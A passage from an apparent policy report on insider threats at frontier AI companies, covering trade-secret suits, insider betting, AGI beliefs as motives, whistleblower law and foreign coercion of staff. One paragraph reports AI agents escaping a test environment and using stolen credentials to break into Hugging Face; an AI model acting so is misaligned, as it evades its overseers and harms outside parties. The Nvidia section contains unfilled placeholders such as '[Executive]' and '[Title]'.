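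States can pay the most. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that a country might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model, but doubts that stolen weights are generally worth that much. Openly available models may be only a few months behind. A thief with fewer chips than OpenAI could not undercut it by selling access to the same model, and the weights alone teach a buyer little about how to train the next one. Banerjee sees more value in an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research, since it could help a lagging country catch up.

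If $100 million is a realistic offer, it is far more than the person with $2 million would need in any column of the table. It would also be enough for the person with $50 million, unless they see a 30 per cent chance of being caught and ruined.

### Changing jobs and stealing secrets

For most AI staff who want more money, joining a competitor is easier and safer than selling secrets. They are allowed to take their skills, reputation and general understanding of the field with them, but not to take files or pass on particular secrets.

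The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that has economic value because others don't know it, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Copying such information without permission or disclosing it in breach of a duty of secrecy can be misappropriation. An engineer can therefore break the law by describing a secret training method from memory, without taking any documents or files. Employment contracts often go further. xAI's confidentiality agreement covers "know-how" and any non-public information that a competitor could use against the company, and it still applies after the employee leaves.

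Much of what an experienced researcher knows lies somewhere between general skill and a particular secret, and it is hard for a former employer to show which of the two a rival is using. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026. She found that xAI had pointed to eight people who left at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). xAI then amended its complaint. In her second ruling, Lin treated questions about an applicant's past projects as a routine part of hiring, writing that employers could otherwise face liability whenever they asked about a candidate's earlier work (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*).

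### The case against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li, one of the engineers in that dispute, had just become a multimillionaire, according to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which gives only the company's side. Li joined in February 2024 as one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and had access to all the technology behind its Grok models. In the summer of 2025, xAI arranged for him to sell about $7 million of his shares in two batches. It says it agreed to the second sale, worth $2.2 million, partly to keep him.

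The money from that sale arrived on 25 July. xAI alleges that Li copied confidential files to his personal storage the same day and tried to hide it. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On his last day, he signed a statement that he had returned everything. xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of its security logs. It also says that Li, with his lawyer present, admitted in a handwritten statement that he had taken the files.

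Li's reported response concerns the court's powers more than the alleged theft. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), his lawyer conceded at a hearing on 2 September that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but objected that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. The concession was not an admission of theft. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. The court left his objection about self-incrimination for later.

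As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public verdict on xAI's claims against Li. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that in June Judge Lin again dismissed the separate suit against OpenAI, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take its secrets. That ruling did not decide whether Li took them.

If xAI's allegations are true, $7 million did not keep Li loyal, and the second payment removed one of his reasons to stay. But that does not show that he took the files for money. Under the assumptions of the bribe calculation, a person with $7 million would want about $36 million to run a 30 per cent risk of ruin. xAI's complaint against him describes a job offer but no payment for the files. An engineer about to change jobs might copy his work because he expects it to be useful or thinks of it as his own,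 without considering how much money would justify the risk.

### Betting on inside knowledge

Staff can also make money from secrets without giving them to anyone. Prediction markets such as Polymarket let people bet on future events, including AI model release dates. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired, says that OpenAI dismissed an employee for using its confidential information in connection with such markets. The company has not named the person or described the trades.

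Other people may have done the same. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 bets on OpenAI-related events, placed from 60 accounts, as suspicious. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts together bet $309,486 on the correct outcome. In November 2023, two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, a new account bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never placed another bet. None of this proves that OpenAI staff were responsible, since a friend or business partner could have had the same information, and some outsiders guess well.

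In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, an information security engineer at Google, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. According to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026), they allege he made $1.2 million on Polymarket by betting on Google's most-searched people of 2025 after seeing the company's internal data. The data concerned web searches, not AI models. Google said he had used a tool available to all its employees, and put him on leave. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* calls the allegations novel. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, and there appears to be no ruling yet.

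Some of these sums are tiny compared with what AI staff own. Under the bribe calculation, a person with $2 million who would be ruined if caught should refuse $16,000 unless they think the chance of being caught is below about 0.3 per cent. Anyone at an AI company who bets on its secrets probably thinks detection is very unlikely, expects a mild punishment or does not see the bet as a betrayal. Anthropic's listing has created another such opportunity, because its staff can now trade the company's shares on news that investors have not heard. However, insider trading in shares is a familiar crime that regulators look for.

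## Which beliefs about AGI could lead staff to break their employer's trust?

Many people at frontier AI developers expect that, within a few years, AI will be able to do almost any intellectual work at least as well as a person. They disagree about whether this artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be safe, who should control it and who should be able to use it. Some of these beliefs could make breaking an employer's trust look like a duty. Staff who feel such a duty may not want payment for acting on it, so an employer cannot rely on high salaries to keep them loyal.

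### AI could kill everyone

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that there is a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. He thinks Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human).

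*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this fear. It argues that companies are racing to build systems that can improve themselves, which could make progress uncontrollable. These systems may have goals that no human overseer shares and abilities that none can contain. It also argues that every company spends too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

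Someone who accepts this could conclude that they should leak evidence of danger or sabotage the research. The world has about 8 billion people, so a 10 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths. If delaying one project cut the chance to 9.99 per cent, the delay would save 800,000 lives on average, and breaking a contract or going to prison would seem trivial to them by comparison.

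The weak point is the assumption that the delay would help. A less careful rival might take the lead, or the company might respond by shutting its safety researchers out of sensitive work. If the sabotage raised the chance of extinction by the same hundredth of a percentage point, it would cause 800,000 expected deaths. Nobody can measure changes that small, so the saboteur would be guessing whether the effect was good or bad. There appears to be no public case of an employee sabotaging a frontier developer's work for this reason.

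### Powerful AI should be open to everyone

Supporters of open models want developers to publish model weights so that anyone can run, study and change the models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that this would spread the benefits of AI and stop a few companies from holding all the power. An employee who agreed might feel justified in publishing their employer's weights.

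There is no public case of a frontier developer's own employee releasing weights out of conviction. Two leaks came close, but both companies had already given the weights to outsiders, and the motives are unclear. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA models, and about a week later someone posted them on the anonymous message board 4chan. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model.

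People with this belief also have a lawful alternative, which is to join a developer that publishes its weights. Openly available models are already close behind the best closed ones, so a leak might give the public access only a few months sooner.

### One country must win, or must not

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States and its allies must develop superintelligence before China. Most people who hold this view would want to protect their employer's secrets. But if they thought the company was careless with them, they might bypass it and go to their own government. Someone who believed that no country should have a monopoly might instead help the country that was behind, as some of the atomic spies did.

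*OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, relays Aschenbrenner's account of taking his concerns to OpenAI's board. He had written a memo on how well the company protected its weights and algorithmic secrets, especially from the Chinese Communist Party, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. The human resources department gave him an official warning and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. The main official reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers, but he says the company told him he was fired rather than warned because of the security memo. OpenAI told the New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure.

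There appears to be no public case of AI staff giving secrets to any government because of a belief about which country should have AGI.

### No company's leaders should hold this power

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation prompted Hubinger's remarks, argued that private companies should not decide on their own to develop such powerful systems. Someone who feared what a chief executive might do with a superintelligent model could expose the executive's plans, block their access to the model or alter it to disobey them. An altered model would be dangerous even if the insider meant well.

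The best-documented attempt to remove an AI company's leader was made through its board. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Sam Altman's conduct and sent it to the independent directors as a disappearing message. The board removed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. Sutskever acted secretly, but the directors were entitled to hear the complaint and had the authority to dismiss Altman. There is no public case of staff tampering with a model to restrain their leaders.

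### The model itself deserves protection

Some people think AI models may have feelings or interests of their own. An employee who was sure of this might copy a model to save it from deletion, or refuse to take part in retraining it. The closest known case is that of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. He published conversations with it and said he had found a lawyer to represent it. Google rejected his claim, put him on leave and then dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality and data security policies.

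Lemoine broke those rules openly and under his own name. No employee is publicly known to have secretly copied a model for the model's sake. Anthropic removed one possible reason for doing so in November 2025, when it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. Persuasive models could also strengthen any of these beliefs in the people who work with them.

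### The resignations of 2026

In 2026 several people who feared a catastrophe left their companies and publicly explained why. Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. According to Stanciuc, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

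AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to AP's requests for comment, though Anthropic had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that he was due to testify on AI a month later, at the request of the city council's speaker. He probably could not have had this effect by acting in secret, because people listened to him as a named researcher who had just given up his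 job.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks after Coxon resigned. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports behind 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the essay in which he explained why he left. Robinson thought trial and error had worked well for OpenAI but was becoming too dangerous as its models improved. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and layers of backup, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

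Robinson complained about how the whole company worked, telling Simon (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* that its "culture is broken". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

In an open letter published on 8 October in the newsletter Transformer, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, told people who prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies. He accepted that there were real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources the public lacks. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their wish to release the next model. He also rejected the arguments that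 the United States must beat China and that one company must win because only it would behave morally.

Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter mentioned more than $200 million in new funding from Canada and Germany. That interest is relevant to readers deciding whether to resign, though it does not make his argument wrong. He did not ask anyone to take documents or damage anything.

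### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is harder to judge because the two sides disagree about what the researchers did. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

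On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, replied a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they denied mishandling sensitive information and said communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before.

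In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of the violations. Korbak said the company told him, without giving details, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. The letter said Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details before sharing materials. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

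The dispute is about how much a researcher may tell an outside evaluator whom the company invited in. The public evidence doesn't show whether the researchers broke a clear rule or OpenAI applied a vague one to people it found inconvenient. Neither account involves a foreign government or a rival seeking commercial secrets.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that unhappy members of an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change things by complaining (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and more willing to complain first. A believable threat to leave gives a complaint more force. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about a problem may go early, and the organisation loses its best critics.

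Hirschman also noticed that some harms still affect people after they leave an organization, unlike the bad shoes a former employer makes, which they can simply forget. Coxon can stop working on superintelligence, but he would still have to live with the consequences if someone else built it. People in that position have a reason to keep speaking after they leave, as Coxon did, or to influence the companies in another way. Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, where he can help check several developers from outside.

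The same reasoning can keep people in jobs they have doubts about. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government, partly because they hoped to prevent something worse. In a Time interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon described a similar mood at AI companies, where colleagues had accepted that the race would happen and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could. If many of them followed Bengio's advice, fewer people at the companies would be likely to object to a dangerous decision or report it.

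No one appears to have publicly accused Coxon, Robinson or Benton of taking or leaking anything. This fits the idea that open dissent replaces secret action, since a person who can speak out or leave has less reason to steal or sabotage. But the evidence is one-sided, because people who act secretly are harder to find than people who dissent openly.

Insiders can also leak after open dissent fails. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War known as the Pentagon Papers, offered the documents to members of Congress before he gave them to the New York Times in 1971. Dissent and leaking can happen at the same time. When Google staff objected in 2018 to a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, thousands signed a petition, about a dozen resigned, and reporters obtained internal emails about the contract. Google decided not to renew it.

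Some AI staff have said in advance when they would consider it right to go public. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked the companies to set up an anonymous way to report risks, and agreed to use it first once it existed. They also asked for protection if they published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

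A company therefore has a practical reason to let staff complain. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which the company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, executives lose interest, some staff speak out, and the company reorganises the team in response. Staff who see this may conclude that people who speak openly achieve nothing and lose their jobs. Most would probably keep quiet or leave, but a few might leak secretly. But a company can't tolerate every disclosure made in the name of safety if it wants to keep its secrets.

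### Whistleblowing, leaking and espionage

In *Why Spy Now?* (2017), published in a CIA journal, psychologist Ursula Wilder distinguishes espionage from leaking mainly by who receives the information. Wilder defines espionage as secretly giving classified information to a party the spy knows is working against their country, usually through a trained handler who tries to keep the spy undetected. Leakers make the information public without permission, usually through journalists or the internet, and most are not paid.

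Wilder calls both espionage and leaking "spying" because in each case an insider deliberately abuses their access. A whistleblower, by contrast, reports suspected wrongdoing or danger through a channel that law or policy protects. Suppose an employee has a document showing that a dangerous model escaped from a test. Sending the document to the state attorney general could be whistleblowing. Giving it to a newspaper would be a leak, though perhaps one that served the public. Secretly passing it to a foreign intelligence service would be espionage, even if the employee acted out of the same fear of AI in all three cases.

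A careful whistleblower would remove any description of a secret training method from a document before disclosing it. An employee who copied thousands of unrelated files would find it hard to argue that they only wanted to report a danger.

Wilder thinks that people who spy or leak usually have a vulnerable personality, face a personal crisis and find an opportunity. The personality traits are psychopathy, narcissism, immaturity and grandiosity, though she notes that many people with some of them never do anything wrong. The crisis may be a bankruptcy or a divorce, but it can also be a deep-seated belief hidden from colleagues. The internet makes the opportunity easier to find, and online admirers can encourage someone who also wants attention or revenge to leak "for the greater good".

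Wilder's model is useful as a warning that a stated belief may not be the whole motive. It is less useful for judging people like Ellsberg, because she deliberately focuses on self-serving spies and leaves out heroic ones. The model is also based on people who handled classified information. Company secrets have a different legal status, and a company may have a financial interest in hiding a danger from the public.

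### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at frontier AI developers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. A contract cannot remove the right to make these reports.

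The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps create or release a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them in the same way without the report.

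These protections have large gaps. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher may not qualify, and contractors do not. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists. It also does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, so it might not have helped the three OpenAI researchers even if their account is correct. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly when they report a suspected violation of law. Building superintelligence is legal, and a general fear that it will kill everyone is probably not specific enough for SB 53.

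Federal law offers only partial protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities fraud. Now that Anthropic is listed, this could cover an employee who reports that the company has misled investors about a serious safety problem.

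In 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked OpenAI about its protections for whistleblowers, to find out whether federal intervention might be necessary. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced in May 2025, would fill several gaps in whistleblower protection. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and protect reports about substantial and specific dangers even if nobody had broken a law. Someone who lost their job illegally could get it back, with double back pay. There appears to be no sign that the bill had become law by early December 2026.

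### The unilateralist's curse

Secret action has another problem, even when the person means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) illustrates it with a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and disagree about whether to publish the discovery. If each of them can publish alone, the decision falls to whoever thinks most highly of publishing, and that person is more likely than the others to have overestimated the benefit.

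Suppose N employees could each release a model's weights, and that the release has a true value V, which is negative if it does harm. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error with an average of zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. They act if their estimate is above zero. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance that at least one person acts is

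1 − Φ(−V/σ)^N

where Φ(−V/σ) is the chance that any one person holds back. If the harm is twice the typical error, −V/σ is 2, and each person holds back with a probability of 97.7 per cent. With 100 people, the chance that all of them hold back is only about 10 per cent.

| True harm compared with the typical error | 1 person | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 16% | 82% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
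| Twice as large | 2.3% | 21% | 90% | almost 100% |
| Three times as large | 0.13% | 1.3% | 13% | 74% |
| Four times as large | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

The real chances are much lower. Most people would not commit a crime just because they thought the benefits slightly outweighed the harms. Colleagues also read the same research and talk to each other, so their errors are not independent. But the table shows why a company with thousands of thoughtful employees can still have one who makes a terrible mistake with good intentions.

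Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. In the example with 1,000 people and a harm twice the typical error, keeping the total chance of a release to 5 per cent would require each person to act only if their estimated benefit was at least about 1.9 times the typical error. People can also compare their estimates with those of others, but this is hard for someone planning a secret leak, because asking colleagues would reveal the plan. A whistleblower who goes to the attorney general lets someone else check the evidence before anything irreversible happens, and someone who resigns leaves the final decision to others.

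The three philosophers acknowledge that progress has often come from people who ignored the majority. A rule that always favoured the majority would have silenced some of them. The curse also applies to the companies. If several developers could build superintelligence, the first to try may be the one that most underestimates the danger. This is close to what Benton and Coxon fear.

### Does this stigmatise concern about safety?

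Listing fear of extinction as a possible motive for betrayal could give employers an excuse to treat safety researchers as suspects. Aschenbrenner's account shows that a company could also treat a warning about espionage as misconduct. If staff think their honest opinions about AI will count against them, they will stop giving them, and the company will hear about fewer problems.

The fear is also too common to show which staff might break their employer's trust. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that the companies building the most powerful systems admit their products pose catastrophic risks. He wrote in a later letter that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the council very similar speeches. Watching everyone who shared the fear would mean watching mostly loyal people, as would using a checklist based on the four MICE motives.

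Belief still matters as a motive. Divided loyalties were the main motive for about a third of the Americans who began spying in 1990 or later, and someone who releases model weights for the good of humanity can do as much damage as someone who sells them. Staff could also betray their employer because they support openly released AI or want their country to win the AI race, so a company that worried only about pessimists would miss other people with reasons to act.

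Gekker and colleagues list among the field's priorities vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. Vetters could check whether someone has lied about their contacts or broken security rules without asking how likely they think human extinction is. Limits on copying model weights can apply to everyone, whatever they believe about AGI.

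## How could a foreign state recruit or pressure AI staff?

An employee who doesn't want a bribe and has no quarrel with the company may still help a foreign state out of fear, or because they feel they owe somebody a favour. Coercion is rare in the American espionage databases, and it played a part for only two of the 67 most recent spies in Herbig's 2017 report. But many of the 67 held security clearances, which meant the US government had checked them for foreign relatives and other ties that a hostile service could exploit. AI developers hire from all over the world and mostly don't run such checks, so coercion may be a bigger problem for them than the databases suggest.

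### Relatives abroad

A foreign government can pressure an employee who lives outside its control by threatening relatives who live within it. A parent or sibling might lose a job, a passport or their freedom. The threat doesn't have to be explicit. It may be enough for a security officer to visit the employee's parents and ask politely about their daughter in San Francisco.

China has used relatives to pressure people in the United States. In 2023 a New York jury convicted three men over a campaign to make a former Chinese official living in New Jersey return to China. The organisers had flown his elderly father over from China to persuade him.

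The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) describes two men whom US authorities arrested over work for the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. One of them, a permanent resident in Oregon, had allegedly found a source in the US Navy and photographed a naval base. After their arrest, both men said they had not been free to refuse the ministry. That may be true, but they may also have said it because they faced prison, and the newspaper gives no details of any threat.

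### Laws that require citizens to help

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask them for help. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

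No American court would make an engineer in California carry out a legal duty to help the Chinese state. In practice, the duty's force depends on what the engineer still has in China, such as parents, property or the hope of moving back. Citizenship is therefore a poor measure of how exposed someone is. China does not recognise dual nationality, so an engineer who becomes an American loses their Chinese citizenship and, on paper, the duty to help. But if their parents still live in Nanjing, they may have much more to fear than a Chinese citizen with no close family in China.

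The law can still make an approach more effective. An officer who cites it can present a request to steal as official business, and the employee can tell themselves they had no choice.

### Secrets and favours

Blackmail depends on a secret that the target is afraid to reveal, so an employer's rules partly determine how much leverage a foreign service can get. Burkett recalls that during the Cold War the US government warned everyone with a clearance that "deviant" behaviour put them at risk of blackmail. The government counted homosexuality as deviant and dismissed people for it, so gay officials had a strong reason to hide their private lives, and blackmailers could threaten to expose them. An AI company that dismissed anyone who was late in reporting a foreign contact would create the same problem on a smaller scale.

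Favours are a gentler way to get leverage. In 2014 Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, arranged a tour of the company's offices for Saudi visitors. Later that year a senior Saudi official gave him a luxury watch, and Abouammo began looking up private information about accounts that criticised the kingdom. He also received at least $200,000. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other crimes. Prosecutors also accused a Twitter engineer of looking up more than 6,000 accounts for the Saudis, but he flew to Saudi Arabia before the FBI could arrest him.

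Accepting an expensive gift, such as a watch, makes the giver's next request awkward to refuse. An employee who hasn't declared the gift could also be fired for it, so the giver can threaten to reveal it once gratitude wears off.

### From a networking message to a request

The case of Yanjun Xu, an MSS officer who targeted aviation companies, shows how gradual an approach can be. In March 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati, who had grown up in China, accepted a LinkedIn request from an official at a university in Nanjing, who then invited him to give a talk. When the engineer travelled there about two months later, his hosts paid his expenses and a fee, and introduced him to Xu, who used a false name and claimed to work for an association that promoted science.

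The FBI found out about the trip and confronted the engineer later that year. He agreed to cooperate, and agents monitored Xu's requests from then on. In January 2018 Xu asked for information about specifications and design processes, and the engineer sent him a two-page document that GE had approved. In February Xu asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer and suggested that they meet in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived for the meeting in April.

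Xu was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. A jury convicted him in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

Before he was asked for documents, the engineer had done little that his colleagues would find odd. AI researchers accept messages from strangers and give talks abroad for modest fees all the time, and many also advise start-ups or investors. A rule against every unusual contact would therefore be unworkable, but a request for unpublished details or a list of somebody's files is a much clearer warning sign.

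A joint government bulletin in June 2026 warned about foreign recruitment through job sites. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in Washington in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of Chinese intelligence, had used this approach. He advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 CVs, about 90 per cent of them from US military and government staff with security clearances. His Chinese contacts told him to find out whether potential recruits were unhappy at work, had money problems or had children to support. He paid some of them to write reports, which he said were for clients in Asia.

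A fake job advert saves a foreign state's recruiter a lot of work, because applicants describe what they have worked on, and applying suggests that they want more money or a change. The recruiter can start by asking for a harmless-looking report based on public information, then pay more as the questions become more specific.

Some people help a foreign intelligence service without ever knowing it. The Korea Daily reports that in September MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, described a China-linked research institution that had funded AI and cybersecurity research in Britain and secretly passed the results to Chinese intelligence. More than 100 researchers may have contributed unwittingly. They had no motive for betrayal, so checks on their debts, beliefs or grievances would not have revealed the problem.

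### Would a coerced insider be good enough for one theft?

The CIA objects to coercion because resentful agents do as little as they can. This is a serious problem for an intelligence service that wants reports from a ministry for ten years. It matters less for a service that wants model weights, because one successful theft provides the whole model, so an agent who does the minimum may be enough.

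Suppose a coerced insider has a 5 per cent chance each month of confessing, refusing to continue or giving themselves away. The chance that they last five years is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for a theft that takes one month. The monthly figure is only illustrative, but any risk that builds up over time makes a short operation more likely to succeed than a long one.

Burkett also notes that the FBI and other American law enforcement agencies regularly coerce informants, often by overlooking an offence in return for cooperation. They can do this because they have influence over whether the person goes to jail. A foreign service has similar leverage over an employee if it can imprison the employee's brother.

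Coercion would probably work less well for obtaining algorithmic secrets than for obtaining a model. An unwilling insider could hand over an old or damaged copy of a model, but the foreign service would probably notice as soon as it ran the copy. If the insider left out an important detail of an algorithm or described a method that had failed, the service might spend months and a great deal of computing power before finding out. The service would also want someone to answer questions, and resentful people are poor sources for that, so friendship or money would probably work better.

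Intelligence services also risk exposure when they make threats. A failed friendly approach can look like ordinary networking, but the target will recognise an explicit threat. If each employee has a 30 per cent chance of reporting a threat, the chance that none of five threatened employees reports it is only 17 per cent (0.7^5). A state that wants to steal one model may therefore threaten a single well-chosen person and use quieter methods on everyone else.

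### The Nvidia affair

In November 2026, a possible case of compromise involved the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips that developers use to train and run their models. Nvidia is not a leading developer of frontier models, so the case does not concern the theft of a frontier developer's weights.

The New York Times reported in late October that US authorities believed a Chinese businesswoman, Alice Huang, was a spy. She had run Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power and had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips. *The mysterious woman at the center of Nvidia's Chinese spy scandal* (Scribner, 2026) recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), then admitted to a romantic relationship in a letter to his staff on the weekend of 7 and 8 November. He did not name her.

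Nvidia's board opened an investigation into whether a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Jensen Huang, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Probe Into Jensen Huang After Affair Admission* (2026). The board said it had no reason to believe that Alice Huang had obtained trade secrets. US intelligence officials had reportedly concluded that she was an asset of China's Ministry of State Security, while Beijing called the allegations smears, according to Tatlow's *What Kind of 'Asset' Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?* (2026). An asset can be anything from a trained officer to a businesswoman who answers an official's questions. US agencies disagreed about which of these she was, according to a CNN report cited by The Korea Daily.

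[Executive] resigned on 12 November, the night after reports appeared of another alleged affair, with an employee who reported to him, so the spying allegations were not the only pressure on him. *[Title]* ([Author], [year]) reports that the company's investigation continued after he left.

Jensen Huang was gone for only 11 days. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pulls off an unlikely comeback* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the board rejected his offer to return on 17 November, then reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump had lobbied for him publicly and privately. The board said that, based on input from senior levels of the US government, it was confident his return posed no national security risk. Three days later, AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026) reported that officials at the White House, the FBI and the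 CIA had been debating in recent days whether Alice Huang was a spy.

Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he met Alice Huang at a dinner for new customers in late 2023 and had a sexual relationship with her from late 2024 until early 2026, according to ABC News' *Key takeaways from Jensen Huang's heated congressional hearing* (2026). He does not believe she is a spy. He had held a security clearance but did not tell the government about the relationship, and said his lawyers had told him he did not need to.

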